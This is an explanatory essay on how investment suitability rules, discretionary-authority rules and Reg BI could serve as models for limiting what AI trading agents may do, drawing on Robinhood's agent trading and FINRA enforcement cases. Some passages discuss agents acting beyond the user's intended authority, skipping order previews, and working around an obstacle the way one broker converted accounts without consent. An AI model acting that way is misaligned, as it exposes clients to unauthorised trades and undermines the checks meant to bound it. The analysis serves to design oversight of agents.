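# Investment suitability and mandate rules as a model for limiting what AI agents may do

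## Advisers, AI agents and the problem of acting within limits

Investment suitability rules and investment mandates limit what a financial professional may do with another person's money. A suitability rule requires the professional to have a reasonable basis for believing that an investment fits the client. A mandate is a written set of limits, such as a cap on holdings of any one company's shares, within which a manager may invest a client's or a fund's money. Firms have built software that checks orders against such limits and blocks those that would break them.

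AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by sending requests to other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Someone has to decide which requests the agent may send, for whom and when, and some mechanism has to enforce those limits. *GenAI*, a chapter of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists as one risk that agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

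### The parties and their regulators

The client is the person whose money is at stake (FINRA's texts say "customer"). A broker buys and sells securities for the client and often suggests what to buy. The SEC's public guide, *Investment Advisers*, defines an investment adviser as a firm or person in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. According to the guide, advisers typically continue to monitor the client's investments and charge a percentage of the account's value. An asset manager invests the money directly, usually for a fund or an institution such as a pension scheme, under a mandate. Most American asset managers are legally investment advisers.

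The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees brokers and the larger investment advisers, while smaller advisers generally answer to a state regulator. Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulator that writes and enforces rules for its member firms. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes it as a private, not-for-profit membership organisation that works under the SEC's supervision.

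The law distinguishes brokers from investment advisers, but many people work as both. Sokobin (2026), in *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, counted 639,723 registered representatives at 3,184 FINRA member firms at the end of 2025, of whom 331,802 were also investment adviser representatives. The same person can therefore owe a client somewhat different duties in a brokerage account than in an advisory account. Here, "adviser" means either role unless the difference matters.

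### One order, from idea to execution

Suppose a client has retired with $400,000 in savings. She has a moderate tolerance for risk and needs income from the money. Her adviser thinks she holds too much cash and is considering putting $40,000 of it into an exchange-traded bond fund.

No rule can stop an adviser from merely thinking about buying a fund for a client. The rules apply once he recommends the purchase to her, because a recommendation triggers the legal duty of suitability. He must have grounds for thinking that the fund suits her, given her investment profile, which records her age, finances, objectives and tolerance for risk. If he has no such grounds, he should drop the order. Otherwise he waits for her answer before trading, unless she has given him discretion, meaning authority to decide and trade without asking her about each transaction.

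Once she agrees, the suggestion becomes an order, which is much easier to test. An order is a short structured record that lists an account, a security, whether to buy or sell, a quantity and perhaps a price limit. In a pre-trade check, software can compare each field against written limits before the order leaves the firm. FINRA's *Investment Advisers* explains that investment advisers use broker-dealers to hold their clients' assets and execute trades. So if the adviser does not work for a broker, the order also passes through a second firm, which can run its own checks.

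The broker then routes the order to an exchange or another trading venue, which may still reject it. If a seller is available at the right price, the trade executes. Clearing then establishes what each side owes, and settlement exchanges the cash for the securities, in the United States normally one business day after the trade. Once the trade has executed, the firm can no longer prevent it. The firm can sell the fund again, but if the price has dropped, somebody has to bear the loss. The client's own check comes last. Another SEC guide, *Working with an Investment Professional*, calls reading the account statement her most important protection against unauthorised transactions, and warns that a client who does not object promptly may be unable to contest a trade later.

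The early checks require judgement and knowledge of the client. By the time the order reaches the market, the checks are fast and mechanical, and they cover little beyond the order and its account.

### The same order from an AI agent

In ordinary speech, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person. Ruppert starts from that meaning in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post on FINRA's website, but says that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that normal supervision relies on. He also lists "trade execution agents" among the types that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore.

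*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that acts for a user by calling tools in a loop until it has finished the task. The user types an instruction in plain language. The model, usually a large language model, can only produce output such as text, so to have any effect it must produce a tool call, a structured request to an outside system. Software around the model passes the call to that system, which acts and returns a result. The result joins the text that the model works from, and the model produces its next call or stops.

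The retired client could hand her money to such a loop today. In May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a large American retail broker, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading system through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that links AI models to outside services. She would open a separate account for the agent, deposit perhaps $40,000, and tell the agent to invest it for a steady income at moderate risk. The agent would fetch her holdings with one tool call and place an order with another. The order would then go through routing, execution, clearing and settlement like any other. The agent would take over the adviser's role of proposing trades and, if the client waives approval, her role of approving them.

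Several things can stop the call before then. The model may decline because its developer trained it to, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training gives only a statistical guarantee. If a probabilistic gatekeeper is right 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can still find and exploit the other 1 per cent. The other barriers are outside the model. The user can leave a tool unconnected. A policy engine, software that allows, refuses or refers each tool call according to written rules, can check calls before they reach the tool. The surrounding software can hold the call until the user approves it. The outside system can also reject the call. For example, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can trade only in the account that the customer opened for it. The customer gets a notification after a trade and can disconnect the agent with a tap.

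These barriers work best when the call has a clear meaning. A request to buy a stated amount of a named fund in a given account has fields that a rule can test, as an order does. Many agents instead operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, which can't be usefully limited in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one remedy, a system called ceLLMate, which checks the messages that the browser sends to a website because those show what the clicks do. Brokerage has an advantage here because the industry has long used structured orders.

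None of Robinhood's controls check whether an agent's purchase suits the client. The company tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, and that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents. It is unsettled whether the law lets a broker leave this much to the customer. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman to ask whether a customer's use of an outside AI agent changes the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size.

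Agent accounts are still uncommon. The Information reported that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 of them by early July 2026. Robinhood has 27.7 million customers, so that is roughly one account for every 400. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* notes that the broker Public also began rolling out agents in March and that SoFi launched its own product in June.

FINRA, by contrast, suggested in its oversight report for 2027 that member firms limit AI agents' system access, keep them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log their activity in detail, and make clear who can shut an agent down, according to the summary in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). Robinhood's approach does not strictly conflict with this advice, because these are suggested practices for firms and Robinhood's customers bring their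 own agents. Still, FINRA now supervises brokers that connect agents to the kind of order systems it suggests keeping them out of.

### Action scope and least privilege

Every checkpoint on either path tests whether an actor may take a particular action for a particular client at that time. The actor's *action scope*, which can be written S(*a*, *c*, *t*), is the set of actions that actor *a* may take for client *c* at time *t*.

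Whether a trade is within scope depends on who makes it, for which client, and when. A broker without discretion may suggest the bond fund to the retired client but must ask before buying it, while a manager with discretion may simply buy it. A $40,000 stake in a speculative technology fund could be reasonable for a 35-year-old with a good salary and $4 million, but a poor idea for the retired client. If she withdraws her adviser's authority on Tuesday, his trades are out of scope from then on. A purchase in the morning can also use up the room under a limit, so that an identical order in the afternoon exceeds it.

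Being able to do something is different from being allowed to do it. A bank clerk with the keys to the vault, for example, can empty it but is not allowed to. Security engineers try to narrow this gap with the principle of *least privilege*, which is to give an actor only the access its task needs, and actions the agent cannot take need no further check.

The principle of least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege would let the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write.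 Nobody could have listed either set of permissions before the user typed the request. There is also no developer to set permissions for each task, only a user who may know nothing about security. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that in practice an agent typically has access to all its tools all the time.

Robinhood's design partly follows the principle. The agent can trade in only one account, so it can lose no more than the customer put there. But it can read the positions, balances and order history of all her accounts, far more than it needs for an instruction such as buying $100 of a share whenever the price drops 2 per cent. Wider access may be justified because good advice needs information. Whether $40,000 in bonds suits the retired client depends on where the other $360,000 is, and an adviser who could see only one account would judge badly. Narrow access still protects the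 client's privacy and limits the damage from a mistake, so a sensible scope may have to let an agent read widely but tightly restrict its actions.

### Rules and standards

Limits can be rules or standards. A *rule* fixes its content in advance, for example by allowing trades only in one account or capping any one issuer at 10 per cent of the portfolio. A *standard* names a quality and leaves its application to judgement, as when an adviser must have a "reasonable basis" for a recommendation. The duties of care that brokers and investment advisers owe to retail clients are standards. They need more explanation than a 10 per cent cap would, and the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations explains them in questions and answers.

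Rules are easy to check but crude. Under the 10 per cent ceiling, the retired client's agent could put $40,000 into each of ten small drug companies with no product on the market. Every order would pass, leaving her with a portfolio that pays no income and could lose most of its value. The same ceiling would block a $60,000 purchase of US Treasury bills, about the safest asset she could own, unless the rule included an exception. A standard would block the drug shares and allow the Treasury bills, if whoever applied it knew her circumstances and had sound judgement.

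For AI agents, the choice between a rule and a standard also determines what can enforce the limit. Ordinary software can apply a rule consistently. A standard needs a person, who is slow, or another AI model, which brings back the 1 per cent of cases that an attacker can look for. Robinhood's documents contain both forms. The limit to one account is a rule, and the company's system enforces it. The sentence "This product may not be appropriate for all investors" leaves the client to judge whether the product suits her, which is the question a suitability standard exists to answer.

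Finance has had to use both forms together, for clients who mostly could not have written the limits themselves. If the retired client replaces her adviser with an AI agent, which parts of finance's method could define what the agent may do, and which could enforce those limits?

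## Authority to act: advice, approval of each order, and discretion

The simplest limit on an adviser concerns who decides. A broker can break the rules by buying even an excellent investment without his client's approval, if the decision was hers. His authority also affects which other duties he owes her, so it makes sense to establish that authority before asking whether the investment suits her.

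### Three grades of authority

An adviser can have one of three levels of authority over a client's account. Under *advice*, he recommends and the client decides. Under *order-by-order approval*, he can also place orders, but only those she has agreed to. Under *discretion*, he chooses trades and places them without asking her about each one. Ordinary brokerage combines advice with approval, as in the retired client's purchase of the bond fund.

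The grades differ in how much they add to the action scope S(*a*, *c*, *t*). Advice adds recommendations but no orders. An approval adds one order, which stays in the set until it executes or the approval lapses. Discretion adds every order that fits the client's written limits, and these orders stay in the set until she withdraws her authority. If the retired client approves a $40,000 purchase of the bond fund, her adviser may make that purchase and no other. If she gives him discretion over her $400,000, he may buy the fund, sell it a month later and buy a security she has never heard of, provided each order fits her limits.

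Approving each order takes the client time and protects her only as far as she reads what she approves. If she gives the adviser discretion instead, she has to make one large judgement about the adviser and then check her account statements regularly.

An AI agent can work at any of these grades. A chatbot with no order tool can only advise. If the software around an agent holds each order until the user confirms it, the agent works under approval. If nothing holds the order, the agent has discretion in practice, whatever the user intended. A human broker without discretion can still type an order into his firm's system, and finance relies on paperwork, supervision and punishment to deter him. A developer can instead build an agent's grade of authority into the software.

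### What Rule 3260 requires

Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a broker may use discretion only after the client has authorised "a stated individual or individuals" in writing to trade for her and the firm has accepted the account in writing as discretionary. Someone at the firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, and must review the account often enough to catch trading that is excessive given the client's resources. This approval replaces the client's, but it can come after the broker has entered the order, which may be too late to stop a bad one.

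Brokers don't need written authority to choose only the time and price of a trade when a client orders a definite amount of a specified security. Suppose the bond fund trades at about $100 a share and the retired client says, "Buy 400 shares, and use your judgement on the price." Her broker can wait for the price to dip that afternoon, but he can't buy 500 shares or switch to a similar fund with lower fees. His discretion expires at the end of that business day unless she signs and dates an instruction that extends it, and he must record his use of it on the order ticket. Institutional clients can give standing instructions that last longer.

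Under the rule, silence counts as consent in one situation. A firm may move clients' cash in bulk from one money market fund to another, for instance when two funds merge, if the clients do not object. It must first send each client a letter comparing the funds' fees and objectives, enclose a prospectus for the new fund, and wait at least 30 days. FINRA probably accepts such weak consent because the new fund is a close substitute for the old one.

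The time-and-price exception would work well for AI agents. Once the retired client has approved a purchase of 400 shares, a policy engine could store the security, the quantity and whether to buy or sell. It could then let the agent choose the time and price until the market closes, and send any other order back to her for approval. If she instead tells the agent that it may always use the order tool, she has given it discretion that never expires, perhaps without realising it. Rule 3260 guards against this by making the broad permission harder to give than the narrow one.

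### Discretion without written authority

FINRA's disciplinary notices for August 2026 include a case that was largely about missing paperwork (FINRA, 2026). Arthur McRae, a broker in New York State, had traded in six clients' accounts without first speaking to the clients on the day of the trades. He chose the securities and the amounts, so the time-and-price exception did not cover him. The clients knew what he was doing and allowed it, but none had authorised it in writing, and his firm had not accepted the accounts as discretionary. He had also told the firm in an annual questionnaire that he did not use discretion. FINRA suspended him for 15 days and fined him $5,000. Like the other brokers and firms described here, he settled without admitting or denying the findings.

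Written authority serves the firm as well as the client, so there is a reason to punish a broker even when his clients allowed what he did. The firm's supervisors review discretionary orders and accounts more closely, which they can't do if they don't know the broker is using discretion. A document also helps when a trade goes wrong and the client remembers the conversation differently. The short suspension suggests that FINRA took the clients' consent into account, although FINRA did not explain the penalty in its summary.

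A client's request can also be too old or too vague to authorise what the broker does. FINRA (2026) reported in June that 11 clients of Paul Snow, a broker in Louisiana, had told him they wanted to sell everything in their advisory accounts. Snow wrongly believed that his firm's policies stopped him from making these sales in advisory accounts. He converted the accounts to brokerage accounts, where each sale carried a commission, and sold the holdings without telling the clients about the conversion or the charges. The clients paid $30,201.52 in commissions that they would not have paid in their old accounts. The firm later reversed the transactions.

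FINRA suspended Snow for six months and fined him $20,000 for leaving out these facts and for using discretion without written authority. His clients had asked for the sales and understood that he would trade, but he did not speak to them on the trade dates. The discretion finding is consistent with Rule 3260, under which a broker without written authority may choose when to sell only on the day the client makes the request.

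Snow's case is more relevant to AI agents. He had a legitimate goal, met what he took to be an obstacle, and got around it in a way that changed what his clients would pay. An agent with a similar instruction and several account tools could do the same. Checking only the sale orders would miss the problem, because the clients wanted the sales. The account conversion would have to be checked too.

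Undocumented discretion can also hide serious risks. According to FINRA, J.P. Morgan Securities failed to supervise a broker who used discretion without written authority and had clients borrow to invest. The firm did not respond reasonably to thousands of alerts about his clients, and it changed their recorded risk tolerances without checking with them. When markets fell in March 2020, lenders' demands for more collateral forced clients to sell at steep losses. The firm has since paid more than $55 million to those who complained, and FINRA fined it $3.25 million in April 2026. Had the clients approved each trade, they would at least have had a chance to notice that their borrowing was growing.

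FINRA's notices cover only the cases in which it imposed sanctions, so they can't show how often informal discretion does no harm.

### When a broker has made a recommendation

Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) is the SEC rule that has covered brokers' dealings with retail clients since June 2020. Like the suitability duty, it applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. In a *self-directed account*, the client picks her own investments and the broker carries out her orders. If the retired client decides by herself to put $40,000 into a small drug company, the broker can buy the shares without asking whether they suit her.

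There are good reasons not to require a suitability check when a broker gives no advice. There is no bad advice to guard against, and checking every order would require the broker to know a great deal about clients who may only want cheap execution. It would also take away their freedom to make choices he thinks unwise.

Self-directed clients still have some protection. In June 2026, Merrill Lynch accepted a $175,000 fine from FINRA because it had not told self-directed customers that they were buying municipal bonds at a discount that could make part of their return taxable as ordinary income. Merrill had to disclose this even though it had not recommended the bonds, which had a total principal value of about $87 million.

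Much therefore depends on what counts as a recommendation, a term FINRA does not define. In its answers to common questions about the suitability rule, FINRA says this depends on the facts and circumstances. Marketing material is not ordinarily a recommendation by itself. If a client asks a call centre whether she can keep her investments at the firm when she moves them out of a workplace pension, answering yes is generally not a recommendation to hold them, because it expresses no view on whether she should. But advice to follow a strategy can be a recommendation even if it names no security.

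FINRA and the SEC have held that a broker who trades for a client without informing her has implicitly recommended the trade. Otherwise brokers could escape the suitability duty by not telling clients about trades beforehand. The principle does not extend to inaction, so a broker who says nothing about a client's existing shares has not recommended that she hold them.

Prompts from a trading app are harder to classify. Regulators generally ask whether a message reads as a call to act and how closely the firm has tailored it to the recipient. A list of the day's most traded shares, identical for every user, looks like general information. A notification telling the retired client that a particular fund suits her need for income, with a button to buy it, looks much more like a broker recommending the fund by phone. A search tool falls somewhere in between. If she asks for bond funds that yield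 over 4 per cent and the app lists them alphabetically, she has mostly made the choice herself, but the firm takes over part of it if it puts one of its own funds at the top and labels it "best match for you".

An AI agent that picks the stock itself raises a different problem, because the broker may have had no part in the choice. Suppose the retired client lets a neighbour choose shares for her and enter the orders through her self-directed account. The neighbour makes every decision, and the broker recommends nothing. An outside AI agent is in roughly the same position as the neighbour, but less so if the broker promotes a particular agent, steers what it buys or earns more from certain trades. The agent's developer might also be giving investment advice for pay, a possibility that Foster and Sherman raised in their letter to the SEC.

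One way to draw the line is to check which fields of the order the client has fixed. If she has fixed the security, the direction and the amount, the agent is carrying out her decision. If she has left the security open, someone else has chosen it, and a regulator can ask whether that was the broker. This would not settle every case, but it would direct attention to the instruction rather than the account's label.

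### Robinhood's Agentic Trading

Robinhood's Agentic Trading, launched on 27 May 2026, is a hard case for this distinction. A customer's outside agent trades in a separate account, which Robinhood classes as self-directed even when the agent picks the shares.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools for agents in June 2026. Seven fetched information: the customer's accounts, portfolio, positions and past orders, current share prices, whether a share could be traded, and a company's ticker symbol. An eighth simulated an order and returned any warnings. The last two placed and canceled orders. None could move money out of the account. The agent could trade only shares and could not sell them short.

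A tool list like this is an enforceable but coarse grant of authority. The order tool lets the agent trade any share Robinhood allows, in any amount the account can pay for. Robinhood's sample instructions call for very different amounts of authority.

| Instruction to the agent | What the customer decides | What the agent decides | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the risks in my portfolio | The question | The analysis | Advice |
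| Rebalance to 20 per cent of one named stock and 80 per cent of another | Stocks and proportions | Number of shares, time and price | Approval |
| Buy $100 of a named stock whenever it drops 2 per cent or more in a day | Stock, amount and trigger | Details of execution | Approval with no expiry date |
| Build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain | The theme | Companies, amounts and timing | Discretion |

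The last three instructions all use the same order tool, so Robinhood can't tell from the tool which grade of authority the customer meant to give.

Whether a customer gets to approve each order depends largely on the agent. Robinhood tells customers that they can review what the agent is about to do, but that an agent told to act without asking can trade without their confirmation. In its launch announcement, Robinhood promised that agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". An agent that misreads the instruction to ask first could skip the preview, and Robinhood warns that agents can misinterpret instructions. A customer who wants to approve every order needs something outside the model to hold each one until they confirm it, such as a confirmation setting in the AI platform.

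Robinhood gave customers firmer controls over a credit card for agents that it launched on the same day. Only the customer can set or change the spending limit, and she can choose to approve every purchase before it goes through. By default, the agent can use only one virtual card and cannot see other Robinhood account information. For share purchases, the main fixed limit on the agent was the amount the customer had deposited.

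Robinhood has also developed its own agent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* sets the terms for its employees to test the agent with real money before any public release. The agent runs on a model from Anthropic, and Robinhood supplies the tools, the interface and the pre-loaded skills. When a setting called Trade Approvals is on, the agent presents each trade and waits for the user to confirm it. When the setting is off, the agent can trade without asking, so this one setting determines whether the whole account operates by approval or discretion.

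Robinhood warned the testers that the setting was unfinished and might not work, and that its default could change without notice. If Robinhood switched the default from on to off, a user who had never touched the setting could go from approving each trade to approving none without deciding to. Rule 3260 does not let a human broker acquire discretion that way.

Users can also set up automations, which can run as often as once a minute and may trade each time. With Trade Approvals off, an automation can keep trading until the user pauses or deletes it. Turning approvals back on stops new instructions but does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. A human broker's authority over time and price would expire at the end of the day. An automation that expired unless the user renewed it would limit the damage from a forgotten instruction.

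The range of investments is growing too. At launch, Robinhood said that options, cryptocurrency, event contracts and futures would follow. The agent in the employee test already had tools for options orders, and its terms allow for accounts that borrow to invest. Options and borrowing both weaken the protection of a separate account, because with borrowed money or certain options strategies, the retired client can lose more than the $40,000 she put in.

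Trading by Robinhood's own agent is harder to treat as self-directed than trading by an outside agent. Under Robinhood's terms, the agent's output is not a recommendation, the user directs the strategy, and she alone must judge whether an investment is suitable. This description is plausible if she tells the agent to buy $100 of a named stock after every 2 per cent drop, but much less plausible if she asks for income at moderate risk and the agent picks the funds. In the second case, a broker's system has chosen an investment and bought it without asking her, which is close to the conduct that FINRA and the SEC have treated as an implicit recommendation. Robinhood could reply that she knowingly switched approvals off, but McRae's clients also knew what he was doing, and their knowledge did not make his discretion proper.

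Rule 3260 does not fit either kind of agent well. It governs discretion held by brokerage firms and their representatives, so it appears not to cover a customer's outside agent. The customer authorises "third-party AI agents" in general to trade for her when she opens the account, whereas a broker's client must name a person. The rule could more easily cover Robinhood's own agent, but software is not a "stated individual". A firm might have to name an employee who is responsible for the agent's orders, or show that the customer still makes the decisions herself.

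### FINRA's advice on firms' own agents

FINRA's guidance is about agents that brokerage firms develop or use themselves. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict what it does. Under technology management, the report lists least privilege as an effective practice for human and non-human accounts. It leaves firms to decide how much authority to give an agent. Ruppert likewise does not advise firms for or against using agents that execute trades, and his post creates no new legal requirements.

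The 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, is more cautious and suggests that firms keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. An agent under those limits could research investments and draft an order, but a person would have to enter it, so in effect the agent would stay at the grade of advice. A firm that followed the suggestion would not run a trade execution agent or release an agent like the one Robinhood tested on its employees. The suggestion matters more as more firms adopt the technology. According to Almazora, a quarter of member firms have now reported to FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

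FINRA has no authority over brokers' customers, so this advice does not cover customers' own agents. A broker could therefore bar its own well-tested agent from the order system while letting in customers' agents it has never examined.

There is still a case for letting outside agents connect to brokerage accounts. Robinhood describes its connection as a replacement for "workarounds or unofficial APIs", the unsupported ways agents could already reach trading systems. A customer who gives an agent her password may expose every account she has. An official connection can confine the agent's trades to one account and lets her revoke its access. But an easy official route will also attract people who would never have tried a workaround, and many of them will give an agent discretion with less formality than a broker must observe to sell a client's shares a day after she asks.

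## Fit to the client: suitability and best interest

Authority determines who may decide on a trade, but a broker with full authority can still recommend a bond that is wrong for the client. Two American rules require a broker's recommendations to fit the client. The older is FINRA's Rule 2111, the suitability rule. Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) has replaced it for recommendations to retail clients but keeps most of its structure.

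### Rule 2111 and the investment profile

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* contains three duties. Two apply to every recommendation, and the third limits excessive trading.

The *reasonable-basis* duty requires the broker to research a product enough to understand its risks and potential rewards, and to have grounds for believing that it suits at least some investors. A complicated new security takes much more research than a government bond. A broker who recommends a product he doesn't understand violates the rule even if the product happens to suit the client.

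The *customer-specific* duty concerns whether the product suits this client, given her investment profile. Rule 2111 names nine factors in that profile: her age, tax status, financial situation, other investments, objectives, time horizon, investment experience, need for ready cash, and risk tolerance. The broker must try to obtain and analyse all nine unless he has a specific, documented reason to leave one out. The profile also includes anything else she tells him in connection with the recommendation.

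In its FAQ on the rule, FINRA describes risk tolerance as a client's "ability and willingness" to lose money for the chance of higher returns. The retired client might be willing to gamble $40,000 but unable to afford the loss. A database field that reads "moderate" does not show whether it measures ability or willingness.

The broker gets most of the profile from the client. Asking her is ordinarily enough, and he can rely on her answers unless there are red flags, such as confusing questions on the firm's form or signs that her mental capacity has declined. If she won't answer, he can't guess, but he may still make a recommendation if he knows enough without the missing fact. If she ticks objectives that seem to conflict, such as preserving her capital and speculating, the firm has to find out what she means.

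Some mismatches are obvious from the client's profile. According to AltsWire's *FINRA Fines David Lerner Associates and Reps More Than $1M*, broker Daniel Todd Lerner recommended a $60,000 stake in a limited partnership to a 92-year-old retiree. Her recorded risk tolerance was "moderate", and the stake was about a quarter of her liquid net worth. FINRA fined him $5,000 and suspended him for two months.

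### Regulation Best Interest

Rule 2111 does not apply to recommendations that Reg BI covers, which are those a broker makes to a natural person who will use the advice mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Rule 2111 still covers recommendations to companies, pension schemes and people who want advice for a business. The customer-specific duty is lighter for institutions. A broker satisfies it if he reasonably believes the institution can evaluate the risks itself and the institution confirms that it is using its own judgement.

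Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty instead. The SEC staff's *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care* explains that this duty extends to every client and to the whole relationship, while Reg BI applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. If one person works as both an adviser and a broker, his duty depends on which role he is acting in when he gives the advice. So the retired client's adviser owes her Reg BI's duties if he recommends the bond fund as her broker.

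eCFR's *Regulation best interest* contains four obligations, including disclosure, conflict of interest and compliance. Under the disclosure obligation, the broker must tell the client in writing about fees, conflicts of interest and any limits on what he can recommend, no later than when he makes the recommendation. Under the conflict of interest obligation, the firm must have written procedures for identifying conflicts and either disclosing or eliminating them. It must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward brokers for selling particular securities within a limited period. The compliance obligation requires written procedures for following the rule as a whole.

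The care obligation most resembles suitability. The broker must still understand the product and match it to the client's profile, but he must also weigh costs explicitly and may not put his own or his firm's interest ahead of the client's. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a guide for small firms, tells brokers to consider a product's liquidity, volatility, unusual features and likely performance in different market conditions, as well as their own financial incentives to recommend it. They should also consider reasonably available alternatives that their firm offers, but they don't have to consider every possible one.

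Regulators judge whether a recommendation complied with the rules when the broker made it. A broker who recommends a sensible fund is not in breach because it falls 20 per cent the following week, but one who recklessly recommends a bond is still in breach if it pays in full.

Reg BI also covers implicit recommendations to hold an investment, whereas Rule 2111 covers only explicit ones. If a broker agrees to review a client's account every quarter and says nothing after a review, Reg BI treats his silence as a recommendation that she keep what she has. An AI agent that checks a portfolio every morning likewise makes a choice each time it does nothing, and a policy engine that tests only orders would not check those choices.

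### The test written as a formula

Let *x* be a recommendation, *c* the client, *t* the time, and *P*(*c*, *t*) her investment profile at that time. For a single recommendation, the care obligation is roughly this:

Fit(*x*, *c*, *t*) = Understood(*x*, *t*) ∧ Matched(*x*, *P*(*c*, *t*)) ∧ Compared(*x*, *P*(*c*, *t*), *t*) ∧ Loyal(*x*, *c*, *t*)

The sign ∧ means "and", so a recommendation that fails any part fails the whole test. *Understood* is true if the adviser knows the product's risks, rewards and costs and reasonably believes that it could be in the best interest of at least some retail clients. *Matched* is true if he reasonably believes that it is in this client's best interest, given her profile. *Compared* is true if he has considered the reasonably available alternatives, and *Loyal* is true if he has not put his own or his firm's interest ahead of hers. Legally, the comparison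 is part of having a reasonable basis, but separating it is useful because software can do much of the comparing. Rule 2111's version would contain only *Understood* and *Matched*, with "suitable" in place of "in the best interest".

| Part of the test | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | Whether the firm has reviewed the product and trained the adviser on it | Whether the review found the ways the product could lose money |
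| Matched | Whether the profile is complete and recent, and whether the product's risk grade exceeds the client's tolerance | Whether the grade and the profile are right, and how much risk the extra income justifies |
| Compared | Whether the firm sells a similar product at a lower cost | Whether the cheaper product is a real substitute |
| Loyal | How much the adviser and firm would earn from each option | Whether the money influenced the choice |

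Each term depends on what the adviser had good reason to believe, so a reviewer needs to know what the adviser knew and considered, as well as the trades and prices. For an AI agent, that means keeping the client profile and product data it retrieved along with its orders.

Suppose the retired client's adviser considers putting her $40,000 into a speculative bond instead of the bond fund. The issuer is a small company with no credit rating. The bond pays 8 per cent a year for five years, has no market where she could sell it early, and comes with a warning that it is only for people with substantial resources. It would pay her $3,200 a year, compared with $1,600 from the fund if the fund yields 4 per cent.

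Software could easily stop this recommendation. If the firm graded products for risk from 1 to 5, the bond would get a 5, and a client with moderate tolerance might have a limit of 3. A second rule could compare the five-year lock-up with the date she expects to need the money.

Someone judging the bond without those rules would need to estimate the chance of default. If the issuer pays in full, the client ends up $8,000 ahead of the fund after five years. If it fails immediately and repays nothing, she ends up $48,000 behind, because she loses her $40,000 and the $8,000 of income the fund would have paid, assuming the fund keeps its value. The bond therefore does better on average only if the chance of failure is below one in seven. Nobody can look up the chance of default for an unrated company, so the adviser would have to study its accounts. Even at favourable odds, losing a tenth of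 her savings would probably hurt her more than an extra $1,600 a year would help. The bond fails *Matched*, and may also fail *Understood* if the adviser hasn't done the research.

However, the risk grades would sometimes give the wrong answer. If she kept nearly everything else in Treasury bills and put only $4,000 into the bond, the purchase might be reasonable. FINRA's guidance on Rule 2111 lets a broker judge a recommendation against the client's whole portfolio if he knows what is in it and she agrees to this. A rule that compares one product's grade with her tolerance would still block the order. If the firm had mistakenly graded the bond 3 because it pays a regular income, the same rule would allow the full $40,000.

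### L Bonds and fund switches

In a similar real case, the SEC (2022) charged the broker-dealer Western International Securities and five of its brokers over L Bonds, unrated debt securities issued by GWG Holdings. Western sold $13.3 million of them between July 2020 and April 2021. According to the SEC, many buyers lived on fixed incomes and had moderate risk tolerances, although GWG had described the bonds as high-risk, illiquid and suitable only for customers with substantial financial resources.

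The SEC alleged that the defendants had not done enough to understand the bonds (*Understood*) and had recommended them to at least seven customers without a reasonable basis for believing that the bonds were in those customers' best interests (*Matched*). It also alleged that Western lacked adequate procedures. The complaint may have singled out seven customers, in a case about $13.3 million of bonds, because a mismatch has to be proved client by client, while an allegation that a firm didn't understand a product can cover all its sales.

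The case against Western International Securities was the SEC's first enforcement action against a broker-dealer under Reg BI, according to freewritings.law's *SEC Settles Reg BI Case Against California Broker-Dealer* (2024). The defendants argued that the rule was too vague to give fair notice of what it required, and the SEC tried and failed to have those defences struck out, as Texas Lawbook reported. The SEC (2024) then settled the case without the defendants admitting or denying the allegations, so the court never decided whether "reasonable diligence, care, and skill" is too vague. The *Final Judgment of Defendant Western International Securities, Inc* ordered the firm to pay $196,468.63, about 1.5 per cent of the value of the bonds it had sold. The five brokers each gave up their commissions on the recommendations and paid a $12,500 penalty.

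The vagueness argument has some force, because a broker can't tell from Reg BI exactly how many hours of research an L Bond requires. But the issuer had published its own description of the right buyer, which a firm could easily have turned into a rule requiring a minimum net worth. Standards are hardest to apply in borderline cases, and if the SEC's account is right, selling these bonds to people on fixed incomes was not a borderline case.

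The SEC's settlement with David Lerner Associates in May 2026 was mainly about costs and alternatives. The firm's brokers had made at least 253 recommendations to sell Class A mutual fund shares, which carry an upfront sales charge, and buy another fund company's Class A shares at nearly the same time. The clients had held the old shares for less than a year. InvestmentNews' *David Lerner Associates botches Reg BI compliance, SEC claims* (2026) reports that the switches led to $230,000 in extra charges, or roughly $900 each. Investment Executive's *Firm settles RegBI breach with SEC* reports that the brokers had not adequately considered these costs, or the option of moving to another fund from the same company without a new charge. The SEC also found that the firm had lacked proper Reg BI procedures from 2020 until April 2026. The firm paid $201,600 in all, and a spokesperson said the problems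 had been resolved.

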